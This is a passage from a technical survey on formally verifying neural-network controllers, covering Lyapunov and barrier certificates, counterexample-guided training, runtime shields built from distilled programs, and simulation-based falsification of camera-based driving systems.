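The rest of the procedure is the CEGIS loop, with gradient descent as the learner. Once the loss on the samples is low, the verifier searches the whole region for violating states, and any it finds are added to the training data.

The verifier is necessary because the loss contains no information about the states between the samples. Chang and colleagues used 500 samples for a pendulum whose two state variables range over a disc of radius 6, which puts neighbouring samples roughly half a unit apart. V could rise anywhere in the gaps. Filling the gaps with more samples quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. A grid with a spacing of 0.5 has 576 points in a square 12 units wide and about 191 million in a six-dimensional cube of the same width.

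Adding counterexamples to the training set doesn't always help. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) compared the usual loop, which adds them, with a method that has no training set and instead reduces the worst violation in the whole region. On a pendulum with two state variables, the usual loop took 8 seconds and the other method took 224. On a drone with 12 state variables, the usual loop had not finished after five days, while the other method took about 66 hours. Dai and colleagues suspect that the networks trained with the usual loop overfitted to the counterexamples and developed large violations elsewhere, but they ran the drone test only three times and call the comparison inconclusive.

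### Three ways to check every state

Chang and colleagues use an SMT solver to search for a state where V is not positive or does not fall. An SMT solver checks whether formulas about real numbers can be satisfied, as a SAT solver does for Boolean formulas. Their solver, dReal, allows a small numerical error, the tolerance δ. If dReal reports that no violating state exists, the conditions hold throughout the region searched. If it returns a state, that state may violate only a slightly stricter version of the conditions. Such a false alarm is harmless because it only adds a training sample.

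dReal accepts almost any smooth network and plant, including tanh neurons and trigonometric functions, but the problem is NP-hard. The cost depends on how complicated the combined formula is as well as on the number of state variables. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the check for a two-link robot with four state variables took about 760 times as long as the pendulum's, and nine times as long as the check for a hovering fan with six. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) names the dependence on SMT solvers as an obstacle to treating systems of higher dimension.

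Mixed-integer programming suits networks of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, y) for an input y. Each neuron is either on or off, which a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent, and the network is linear once all these variables are fixed. The solver maximises the violation of the conditions over the region. If the maximum is zero, the conditions are proved up to the solver's numerical tolerance (about one millionth for Dai and colleagues). If it is positive, the solver also returns the worst counterexample.

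The plant has to be piecewise linear too, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a third network fitted to simulated data. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of on-off variables. For their 12-state drone, V has 36 hidden neurons and appears twice in the problem, at the current state and at the next one. The controller adds 24 neurons and the plant model 20, giving up to 116 on-off variables and about 10³⁵ combinations, although the solver can usually rule out most of them in large groups. Ledesma Martin and Pauli avoid the plant network by enclosing the plant's real equations between linear bounds on each small cell of the region. Their proof therefore covers the real equations, but loose bounds can make the check fail for a valid V.

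Bound propagation with branch and bound is less exact at each step but much faster. For each box of states, the verifier bounds the output of each layer of the networks and uses these bounds to calculate an upper limit on the violation in that box. If the limit rules out a violation, the box is verified. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

In the example of the trolley without gusts, the task is to prove that V(x) = |x| falls for every x from 1 to 4. The next state lies between 0.5 and 2, so V(next x) is at most 2, and V(x) is at least 1. These bounds allow V to rise by 1, because they combine the largest next state with the smallest current state, which never occur together. Splitting the range in half gives [1, 2.5] and [2.5, 4]. On the upper half, V(next x) is at most 2 and V(x) is at least 2.5, so V falls. The bounds are still too loose on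 the lower half, but splitting it into [1, 1.75] and [1.75, 2.5] makes them tight enough, so the proof needs three intervals. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Yang and colleagues extended for this purpose, propagates linear functions of x instead of plain numbers. It would need no splitting here, but it loses precision when the functions being bounded are curved.

An interval from a to b passes this simple test only if b < 2a, so no finite number of intervals can reach 0. Every checker has some difficulty near the target, where V hardly falls. Chang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli all leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, so their proofs show that the plant gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it.

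Bound propagation handles ReLU and tanh networks and plants with trigonometric functions, and it runs well on graphics processors. The computation it needs grows mainly with the number of state variables, because a box must be split along each of them. Yang and colleagues ran it on controllers that an earlier group had verified with mixed-integer programming. Verification was no faster for the pendulum, but the time fell from 448 to 129 seconds for a cart-pole with four state variables and from 1,935 to 217 seconds for an aircraft with six. Li and colleagues report that their version was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal.

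The rerun also uncovered a mistake in the earlier paper, *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023). It had reported that only its method found a stable policy for the six-variable aircraft, but its program had skipped parts of the region. Once Yang and colleagues corrected the program, training no longer succeeded. A programming error can thus lead a sound method to produce a false proof. *LLM2Cert* (2026), in which a language model proposes the certificates, reduces this risk by combining an SMT solver with Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

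### From pendulums to drones

Chang and colleagues used a neural network for the certificate, but their controller was almost always linear. For the pendulum, they proved V valid on a disc of radius 6, whereas the best polynomial method gave an ellipse 1.75 by 1.2. For the fan and the two-link robot, they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical trouble in dReal, so those two results are weaker. Abate and colleagues' Fossil tools made the combination of neural candidates and SMT checks available as general software. *Fossil 2.0* (2023) covers a broad range of properties besides stability and can synthesise a controller together with its certificate.

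Dai and colleagues were the first to train a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function and prove the pair correct. In 10,000 simulated flights of a drone that moves in a vertical plane, their controller reached the target 9,996 times, compared with 8,078 for a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). The LQR failed more often largely because it commanded more thrust than the motors could produce.

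Yang and colleagues changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box, and then certified the largest set V(x) < c that fitted inside. This failed for their planar drone because the box was so large that the search for violations always found some. The new condition requires V to fall only where V(x) is below a threshold, and requires the next state to stay in the box. The certified region can then extend to the walls of the box. During training, a fast gradient search finds counterexamples, and the slower verifier runs only afterwards. With this method, they certified a drone that observes its surroundings through six lidar rays and has to estimate its own state. The proof covers eight dimensions, four for the state and four for the errors in the estimate.

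Training on individual counterexamples still doesn't match the final check, which depends on bounds over whole boxes. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the verifier's bound into the loss. Each training example is a box, the loss is an upper bound on the violation anywhere in it, and the algorithm splits the boxes that fail. By the end of training, at least 94% of the boxes were already proved, and the final check only had to continue from there.

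| Plant | Dimensions | Time of final check: Yang and colleagues / Shi and colleagues | Share of the box certified | Boxes in Shi and colleagues' final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s / 1.8 s | 41% / 88% | 12 |
| Planar drone, state known | 6 | 1.1 h / 49 s | 0.06% / 1% | 154 million |
| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h / 0.8 h | 0.0007% / 0.1% | 2.7 billion |

Each share is the published volume of the certified region divided by that of the box. The shares are small partly because even the largest ellipsoid that fits in an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it. Still, a drone placed at a random point in the box is very unlikely to start where the proof applies.

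*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains barrier certificates with a loss that covers all three barrier conditions over whole sets of states. A loss of zero is therefore itself a proof, and no separate verifier is needed.

Recent work has made checks faster and certified regions larger, but dimension remains a limit. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows for disturbances and uses a graphics processor to speed up the check, but reports that the computation needed for branch and bound grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's plants have only two state variables. Their results also cast some doubt on the need for a neural certificate. On the pendulum, the best neural V certified on average about 2.5 times the area that a quadratic function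 did, but on a vehicle following a circular path, the quadratic function certified 2.3 times the area that the best neural V did.

### Certificates for random disturbances

If the trolley's gusts follow a normal distribution, they have no upper limit, like the noise in Oumer and colleagues' example. A trolley that runs forever will then almost certainly leave the safe states eventually. A proof can instead bound the probability of an accident before the trolley completes some task.

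The tool for this is the supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Lechner, Žikelić, Henzinger and Chatterjee developed neural supermartingale certificates. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) relies on the theorem that a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at 1 or less has a probability of at most 1/β of ever reaching β. For example, a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1/β chance of ever holding β coins, because otherwise the average holding would exceed one coin.

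The certificate V must therefore be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 at the initial states and at least β at the unsafe ones. Until the plant reaches its goal, the expected value of V must also fall by at least some fixed amount per step, which prevents the plant from wandering forever. With probability at least 1 − 1/β, the plant then reaches the goal without passing through an unsafe state.

Suppose the trolley uses u = −0.5x, the gusts have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the task is to get from a start in [−1, 1] to within 0.6 of the middle. With V(x) = x², the expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.25, which is less than x² whenever |x| is above 0.58. V is at most 1 at the start and more than 16 at the unsafe states, so the trolley succeeds with probability at least 15/16, or about 94%. The true probability is far higher, since leaving the safe states on the first step would take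 a gust of seven standard deviations. A more flexible V can bring the bound closer to the true probability, and *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) gives this as a main reason for preferring neural supermartingales to linear ones.

High probabilities are hard to verify, however. A guarantee of 99.9999% requires V to rise from 1 to a million between the initial and the unsafe states. Many verifiers check V on a grid and use its Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply it can change, to cover the states in between, so a steep V needs a very fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise to about 14, and verifies policies at 99.9999%. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the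 approach to plants that evolve in continuous time, and checks the certificate by propagating intervals.

Such a bound holds for every starting state in the initial set. Its probability is taken only over the disturbance, so it depends on the assumed distribution of the gusts. It also covers only a single run. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) uses polynomials to certify that a drone with eight state variables reaches its goal safely within 20 steps with probability at least 0.978. Over 100 independent flights, that bound guarantees only about an 11% chance that all succeed.

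### Larger and partly unknown systems

None of the plants so far has more than 12 state variables, and most of the proofs start from known equations. Work on plants with special structure shows that the approach does not always require both conditions.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies the safety of a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a road network with 1,000. The method needs only a simulator that returns the next state for any chosen state and input, not the system's equations. The plant must be monotone, meaning that raising a state variable or an input never lowers any part of the next state. In a monotone traffic model, for example, extra cars on one road now never lead to fewer cars anywhere later. The unsafe set must also be defined so that adding cars to an unsafe state never makes it safe.

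The trolley with u = −0.5x is monotone because its next state, 0.5x + d, rises with both x and d. One simulator query, for x = 4 with a gust of 1, returns 3. No lower state or weaker gust gives a higher result, so this query proves that the trolley never passes 4 from any state below it. A query for x = −4 with a gust of −1 covers the other side. Similarly, one corner of a box of states gives the worst case for the whole box. Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone plant with a suitable unsafe set is safe exactly when a monotone barrier certificate exists. They train a network whose output never falls when an input rises. Under mild assumptions about the boxes, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of state variables.

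Many machines are not monotone. Even the trolley stops being monotone when the gain exceeds 1, because the motor then pushes it past the middle. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the embedding has to separate the influences that raise each variable from those that lower it, which is hard without knowing the equations.

Repetition is another kind of structure that helps. For large systems made of connected parts, *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) reuses certificates from smaller systems and checks only one part from each group of parts in equivalent positions. There is little evidence either way for large plants without such structure. *LLM2Cert* reports that high-dimensional benchmarks are scarce and nearly all polynomial.

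Replacing unknown equations with a learned model is riskier than querying an exact simulator. Dai and colleagues' learned model of the 12-state drone was noticeably inaccurate, and a more accurate one would have been too large for their solver. They had proved that V always falls under the learned model, and it did in simulations, but it sometimes rose under the original equations. The drone still reached the target every time, but the proof didn't cover those flights. A designer who can bound the model's error can treat it as a disturbance, like the trolley's gusts, and prove the conditions for every error within the bound. The robust Lyapunov functions mentioned above allow for disturbances whose limit varies with the state. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) obtains a controller from data for a levitated iron ball, a plant with only three state variables,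 and dReal confirmed its Lyapunov conditions.

Controller size is a separate limit. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's controllers have 177 parameters, and Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett write in *Closing the Loop* (2026) that the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomy applications. Reasoning exactly about every neuron does not scale to large networks, and only propagating bounds loses too much precision. Simulator queries avoid this problem because each query only has to run the network once, whatever its size. But they require the controller and plant together to be monotone, which ordinary training for performance does not ensure.

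## Can a small verified program stand in for a neural controller?

Verifiers can only handle networks much smaller than the ones engineers would like to use. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) use the trained network as an oracle to find a much simpler program that behaves similarly. They prove that this program, rather than the network, is safe, and let it correct the network while the plant runs. The method only needs the network's output in a given state, so the number of neurons hardly matters.

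One line of arithmetic can stand in for a network with tens of thousands of weights because the program only has to be safe, and keeping a system safe is often easier than making it perform well. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot with a linear controller could stand up but couldn't learn an efficient walk.

### Fitting a program to the network

The user first supplies a sketch of the program. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, with angle η and angular velocity ω, the sketch is

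return θ₁η + θ₂ω

and the search has to find θ₁ and θ₂. It starts with both at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random direction δ in the space of the unknowns.
2. Simulate the plant under two programs, one with θ moved a small distance ν along δ and the other with θ moved the same distance the opposite way.
3. Score both sets of runs. In each state visited, the program loses points for the difference between its action and the network's, and an unsafe state costs a large fixed penalty.
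4. Move θ toward the program with the better score.

If d₊ and d₋ are the two scores and α is the learning rate, the last step is

θ ← θ + α · [(d₊ − d₋)/ν] · δ

The search uses states from running the program rather than the network, because a slightly different action can take the plant to states the network would never have reached, and the program needs guidance there too. For the pendulum, the search found −12.05η − 5.87ω, which counters both the lean (η) and the rotation (ω).

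Zhu and colleagues also tried training the linear program directly on the reward, without the network, for a pendulum whose motor could only apply a force between −1 and 1. Direct training failed despite a lot of tuning, whereas the search guided by the network soon found a linear program that worked. This is a single example, but it suggests that a network can be useful for finding a safe program even if it never controls the plant.

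### Finding the invariant

A solver then tries to prove the program safe. It looks for a barrier certificate E, a polynomial that usually has every term up to degree four. The conditions on the initial and unsafe states are the usual ones, but the condition on each step is stricter than invariance requires:

E(next s) ≤ E(s) for every step the plant can take.

An ordinary barrier certificate may rise as long as it stays non-positive, but E may never rise at all.

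No polynomial can satisfy the stricter condition for the trolley with u = −0.5x and gusts of up to 1. For example, x² − 16 is a valid barrier certificate, because a trolley between −4 and 4 stays there, but a gust of 1 at x = 0 raises it from −16 to −15, which violates the condition. Other polynomials fail too, because the right gusts can take the trolley from any point between −2 and 2 to any other. E would therefore have to be the same at all of them, and a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. However, Zhu and colleagues' tests include a car on a road with unpredictable but bounded curvature, so their solver may in practice use a looser form of the condition.

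The stricter condition makes the search faster. If two polynomials meet all three conditions, so does any weighted average of them, which isn't true under the weaker condition. The valid coefficients therefore form a convex set, which standard solvers can search efficiently.

### Covering the initial states piece by piece

When the solver finds no E, the program may still be safe, and the solver has no failing run to return. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a different kind of counterexample, namely an initial state that no proof covers yet. Their version of the CEGIS loop works as follows:

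1. Pick an uncovered initial state.
2. Fit a program for all initial states within a radius r of it, and try to verify that program. At first, r is large enough to include every initial state.
3. If verification fails, halve r and go back to step 2.
4. If it succeeds, keep the program together with its invariant. Stop if the invariants found so far cover every initial state, which an SMT solver checks. Otherwise, return to step 1.

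The result is a program with branches. If the state lies in the first invariant, the first piece acts. Otherwise, if it lies in the second, the second piece acts, and so on. The active piece keeps the plant inside its own invariant, so the plant never leaves the union of the invariants.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. With position x, velocity y and control action a, its equations are

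dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The oscillator starts with |x| ≤ 2.5 and |y| ≤ 2, and both must stay within 5. The loop happens to pick the state (−0.46, −0.36) first. After shrinking the region around that state, it verifies the policy a = 0.39x − 1.41y. The invariant is much larger than the region the loop started from, but it leaves out the initial state (2.249, 2). The published polynomial is about 1,130 there, and it would have to be zero or less for the invariant to include that state.

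This state becomes the next counterexample, and the loop finds a second policy, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant polynomial is about −160 there. The second invariant leaves out the opposite corner, (−2.5, −2), which the first one covers. Together they cover the whole initial rectangle, so the loop stops with a two-branch program.

### From a proof to a shield

The proof covers the program, not the network. The search made the two approximately similar, and only in the states it sampled. A network could match u = −0.5x everywhere except near x = 3.9, where it leaves the motor off. It would score highly on almost any measure of similarity, but a gust of 1 would still push the trolley from 3.9 to 4.9.

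Zhu and colleagues close this gap at run time by using the program and its invariant as a shield. At each step, the shield uses the plant's equations to predict the state that the network's proposed action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the action goes through; otherwise, the program's action replaces it. Either way, the next state is in the invariant, so by induction the plant stays safe whatever the network proposes. In run-time assurance terms, the network is the advanced controller, the program is the safe controller, and the check on the next state is the decision module.

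When there are gusts, the shield's prediction has to allow for the worst one. For the trolley, the invariant is [−4, 4]. If the network leaves the motor off at x = 2, the trolley ends up between 1 and 3, so the shield does nothing. If the network leaves the motor off at x = 3.5, a gust could take the trolley to 4.5, so the shield applies −1.75 instead, and the trolley ends up between 0.75 and 2.75.

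Earlier shields for reinforcement learning worked only with finitely many states and actions, and shields based on exact reachability calculations were limited to about five state variables. A polynomial invariant covers infinitely many states and is quick to evaluate, which let Zhu and colleagues handle systems with up to 18 variables.

### Results on 15 plants

Zhu and colleagues ran each of 15 networks 1,000 times in simulation, with each run lasting 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds. Eight of the networks failed at least once without a shield, and none failed with one.

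| Plant | State variables | Failed runs, network alone | Branches in the program | Shield interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle: shielded network / program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 2 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 / 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 3 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 / 58.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681 / 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 1 | 236 | 4.66% | 146 / 514 |
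| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 1 | 64 | 8.65% | 375 / 644 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 / 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 / 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 1 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 694 / 1,135 |

The pendulum had to stay within 23 degrees of upright. Its shield prevented all 60 failures by overriding 65 of the network's five million decisions.

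The other seven networks, including ones for a satellite, a motor and data-centre cooling, never failed even without a shield, and their shields never intervened. These tests show that a shield can run without interfering with a good network, adding 2% to 9% to the running time, but they give no evidence that it prevents failures.

In the hardest case, an 18-variable oscillator, the network often kept the system near the safety limit, so the shield intervened in almost 2% of all steps. About 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision. Zhu and colleagues attributed the rest to the penalty for unsafe states, which made the search favour safety over similarity to the network. In the eight-car platoon, interventions outnumbered failed runs because the network often output another unsafe action right after a correction. The shield then had to keep correcting it until the cars reached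 a state that the network could handle.

Since the program is proved safe, one could also use it alone, without a shield. The last column of the table shows how it performs. On all 15 plants, the program took longer to settle than the neural controller. The difference ranged from almost nothing for the motor (12.2 steps against 11.9) to a factor of 3.5 for the self-driving car.

A higher-degree polynomial can describe a larger invariant, so the shield intervenes less, but the polynomial takes longer to find and evaluate. In a separate test on the self-driving car, raising the degree from four to eight reduced interventions by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%. With degree two, the solver found no invariant for the car within two hours. For the eight-car platoon, however, degree two worked and degree eight timed out.

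Zhu and colleagues also changed some of the plants after training. When they made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. Synthesising a new shield took 581 seconds, whereas training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. The new shield prevented every failure, with about nine interventions per run. When they put an obstacle in the self-driving car's way, the network failed 203 times, and the new shield needed about 108 interventions per run, or roughly 2% of all steps. In all these tests, the designer knew what had changed and gave the solver the new equations.

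### What the proof leaves out

The proof by Zhu and colleagues applies to a simplified model of the plant. They approximate the plant's continuous motion with Euler's method, which assumes that the state changes at a constant rate throughout each time step, and they replace functions such as sines with polynomials. They acknowledge that Euler's method can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear plants.

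Euler's method can make a plant look either less stable or more stable than it is. A frictionless weight on a spring swings with constant amplitude, but with an angular frequency of 1 and time steps of 0.01, Euler's method makes the amplitude grow by 28% over 5,000 steps, which errs on the side of caution. For a plant that tips over exponentially, like a pole falling from upright, the method underestimates how fast it falls. The proof would be more convincing if it included a bound on this error.

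The user must also choose the shape of the program and the degree of the invariant. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled expert networks into several classes of small program and found that no class gave the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task. So there is no obvious default, although Zhu and colleagues succeeded with linear pieces on all 15 plants.

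The loop also might never end. The radius r can keep halving forever, either because the plant can't be kept safe from the chosen initial state or because the sketch is too simple, and the loop gives no way to tell which. Even if every attempt succeeds, there is no limit on the number of pieces. All 15 test cases finished, the slowest in about 20 minutes.

### Decision trees

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) distills neural networks into decision trees. A tree selects an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the pole leans more than two degrees to the left. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, builds on an earlier one called DAgger, which runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in each state visited, adds these examples to the training data and trains a new tree.

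DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. In most CartPole states, though, a wrong push does little harm, while in a few it ends the run. VIPER therefore samples each state s in proportion to

V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the return if the network acts from s onward, and Q(s, a) is the return if the first action is a and the network takes over afterwards. The difference between V(s) and the lowest Q(s, a) is the return lost by taking the worst possible action. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967.

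The most informative test is a toy version of Pong, in which the paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. VIPER's 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 trial games. An SMT solver then found a counterexample, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and misses it. The original network didn't make this mistake, so the distillation had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues tried fixing it by hand in two ways, either adding a node at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle slightly. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

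Their proof for CartPole is much weaker. It covers only ten steps of a linearised model, so it doesn't rule out later failures. König and colleagues checked six CartPole policies, three of them from VIPER, and found actual failures in two, both from VIPER.

VIPER separates distillation from proof, so a tree that fails verification has to be repaired by hand or thrown away, whereas Zhu and colleagues' loop automatically searches for another program. The bigger difference is that Bastani and colleagues let the tree control the plant in place of the network. This removes the problem of transferring the proof, but any performance lost in distillation is not recovered. The loss can be small. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 and the network scored 4,189, though nobody proved anything about that tree.

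### What has come since

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents Aegis, the most direct successor to Zhu and colleagues' shield. Aegis is designed to need less computation and intervene less often. It computes the action K of a verified linear program and substitutes K for the network's action c if the two differ by more than a threshold λ, so it has no polynomial to evaluate. For a quadcopter, the whole shield is K = −0.48η − 1.29ω with λ = 0.59.

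In the 2025 version of their paper, Shi, He and colleagues ran both methods on eight plants. The networks alone failed in 79 of 1,000 runs on average, and no runs failed with either shield. Compared with the other shield, Aegis added less than half as much running time, used a quarter of the memory, intervened 313 times instead of 473 and took a third of the time to synthesise.

However, the guarantee is weaker. A CEGIS loop proves the linear program safe for a linearised plant, but the threshold λ comes from an optimiser that tries values in simulation and counts the failures, and 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Aegis doesn't prove that an action within λ of a safe one is also safe. Such a proof would be easy for the trolley. If the network's push may differ from −0.5x by up to λ, the trolley can't get further than 3 + λ from the middle,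 so any λ up to 1 is safe.

The choice of threshold is also critical. With random thresholds, an average of 117 runs in 1,000 failed, more than with no shield, possibly because the linear program is proved safe only from certain states. A badly chosen threshold can let the network take the system out of those states before the program takes over.

Aegis also reports less encouraging performance results. The networks took 13.3 steps on average to settle when unshielded and 23.6 with Aegis, while the linear program alone took 25.1. The shield thus removed almost nine tenths of the networks' advantage over the program. If this is typical, the case for keeping the network is weaker than Zhu and colleagues' results suggest, at least on plants as simple as these.

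König and colleagues' VESPA (2026) trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning, without a neural network, and then verifies it by computing reachable sets. When a set of states becomes unsafe, VESPA traces it back several steps and starts half of the next training episodes from there, so that training focuses on the situations the tree handled badly. On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop without these special starting points reached about 85, so much of the gain came from more training and from keeping only trees that verified at least as well as the previous one. The average return fell from 496 to 423.

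The results were better for a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. None of the 12 original trees provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every start, but in 53 of 60 runs VESPA produced one that did, and the return rose slightly. Like Zhu and colleagues' method, VESPA requires the plant's equations, but its proof, unlike theirs, covers a limited number of steps. König and colleagues point to work by Jain and colleagues (2024) that verifies ensembles of trees without a time limit.

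Researchers still use distillation without a shield for systems too complicated for an invariant. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied teams of five to seven simulated drones that learn to send each other messages. They distilled each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 decision nodes. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test states. They then checked the trees with PRISM, a tool that calculates the probabilities of events in random systems, and the trees met 16 of 18 requirements. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

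At a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the network and the tree choose different actions about four times per drone in a 200-step mission. The PRISM model represents these deviations as random actions, but a network's deviations need not be random and could cluster in tight situations, where collisions happen. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their model is conservative. Instead, they simulated the original networks and found safety figures that differed from the calculated ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is decent evidence about average behaviour, but it is not a proof about the networks. A shield like Zhu and colleagues' would provide a proof, but it would need an invariant for all the drones together.

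## What can be gained when the only check is a simulator?

Nearly all the proofs so far need equations for the plant and a controller whose input is a short list of numbers, such as a position and a speed. A controller that steers by camera takes an image as input instead, and no practical equation gives the image a camera will record on a wet road at dusk. There is no formal specification either, because nobody can write a formula over pixels that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. Listing every case is also impossible, because there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits.

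### Specifying the car instead of the classifier

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) handles the lack of a specification for the neural network by specifying only what the whole car must do. Its example, an emergency-braking system, became the standard illustration of Verified AI. A neural network looks for obstacles in camera images, and a controller brakes if the network detects one. The specification is that the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero, which can be checked without defining "obstacle" in pixels.

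Dreossi and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stationary one from up to 60 metres away at up to 40 mph. Radar covers the last 30 metres, so the camera matters only beyond that. They ran the simulation first with a perfect classifier and then with one that is always wrong. If the car stops in time with both from a given starting speed and distance, the classifier's mistakes are harmless, and if it crashes with both, a better classifier wouldn't help. Only the starting speeds and distances where the two outcomes differ need a search through images.

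The search varies three features of the scene (the other car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness) rather than individual pixels, and a program draws the corresponding image. A sample of 1,000 such images showed that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, often missed cars in the middle of the road. An ordinary error rate would count every miss equally, although their consequences differed. One miss, in a dark image with the other car 40 metres ahead, led to a crash from 25 mph, but another at 50 metres and 28 mph did not. A second network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than five metres away, which made no difference because the braking system relies on radar at that range.

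### How a falsifier searches

VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues presented in *VERIFAI* (2019), automates this kind of search for any system with a simulator:

1. The designer writes a scenario program in Scenic, a language for describing probability distributions over scenes. A program might put one car at a random point in a lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind it.
2. A sampler picks a scene. Passive samplers draw scenes at random or spread them evenly, while active samplers use the results of earlier runs to choose the next scene.
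3. The simulator runs the whole system in that scene, including the camera images.
4. A monitor scores the run against the specification.
5. Failed runs go into a table with their scene features, and the designer looks for patterns.

The score comes from temporal logic, a notation for requirements that involve time, such as "always" and "eventually". The score is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. For "always", the score is the smallest margin at any moment of the run, and for "eventually" it is the largest.

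Suppose a car must always stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle. In the second of these two runs, it brakes one second later than in the first.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, first run (m) | 40 | 28 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 6 | |
| Margin | 35 | 23 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance, second run (m) | 40 | 28 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 3 | |
| Margin | 35 | 23 | 11 | 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

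The score shows that the first run was safe but a near miss, so an active sampler will try similar scenes next. A safe-or-unsafe verdict would only label the run safe.

A search guided by a score can need far fewer runs than random sampling. With the idle controller, random gusts push the trolley out of [−4, 4] in only one five-step run in 1,920. The score of a run is the smallest value of 4 − |x|. Gusts of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6 take the trolley to 1.6, for a score of 2.4, and raising any one of them by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1. A search that keeps each change if it lowers the score therefore reaches five gusts of 1, and a score of −1, within a few dozen runs.

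The search can also find failures that few designers would think to test. In one example from Dreossi and colleagues, a car had to change lanes to avoid a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. VerifAI varied the positions, the colour of the broken-down vehicle and the speed of the approaching car. It found that the neural network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

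### Turning failures into training data

A designer can add these failures to the training data, as Chang and colleagues did with the counterexamples to their neural certificates.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tested this on a network that finds cars in road images. All the images were synthetic. A generator combined 35 backgrounds with 36 car models and varied the cars' positions and the picture quality, so the position of every car was known. After training on 1,500 images, the network had a precision of 98.5% (the share of its detections that were real cars) and a recall of 98.4% (the share of cars that it detected).

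The team then collected images on which precision or recall fell below 75%. They added 750 of them to the training set and kept others for testing. For comparison, they trained another network with standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing images. These are the results on a mixed test set of counterexamples to the original network:

| Images added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
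|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred originals | 69.9% | 81.4% |
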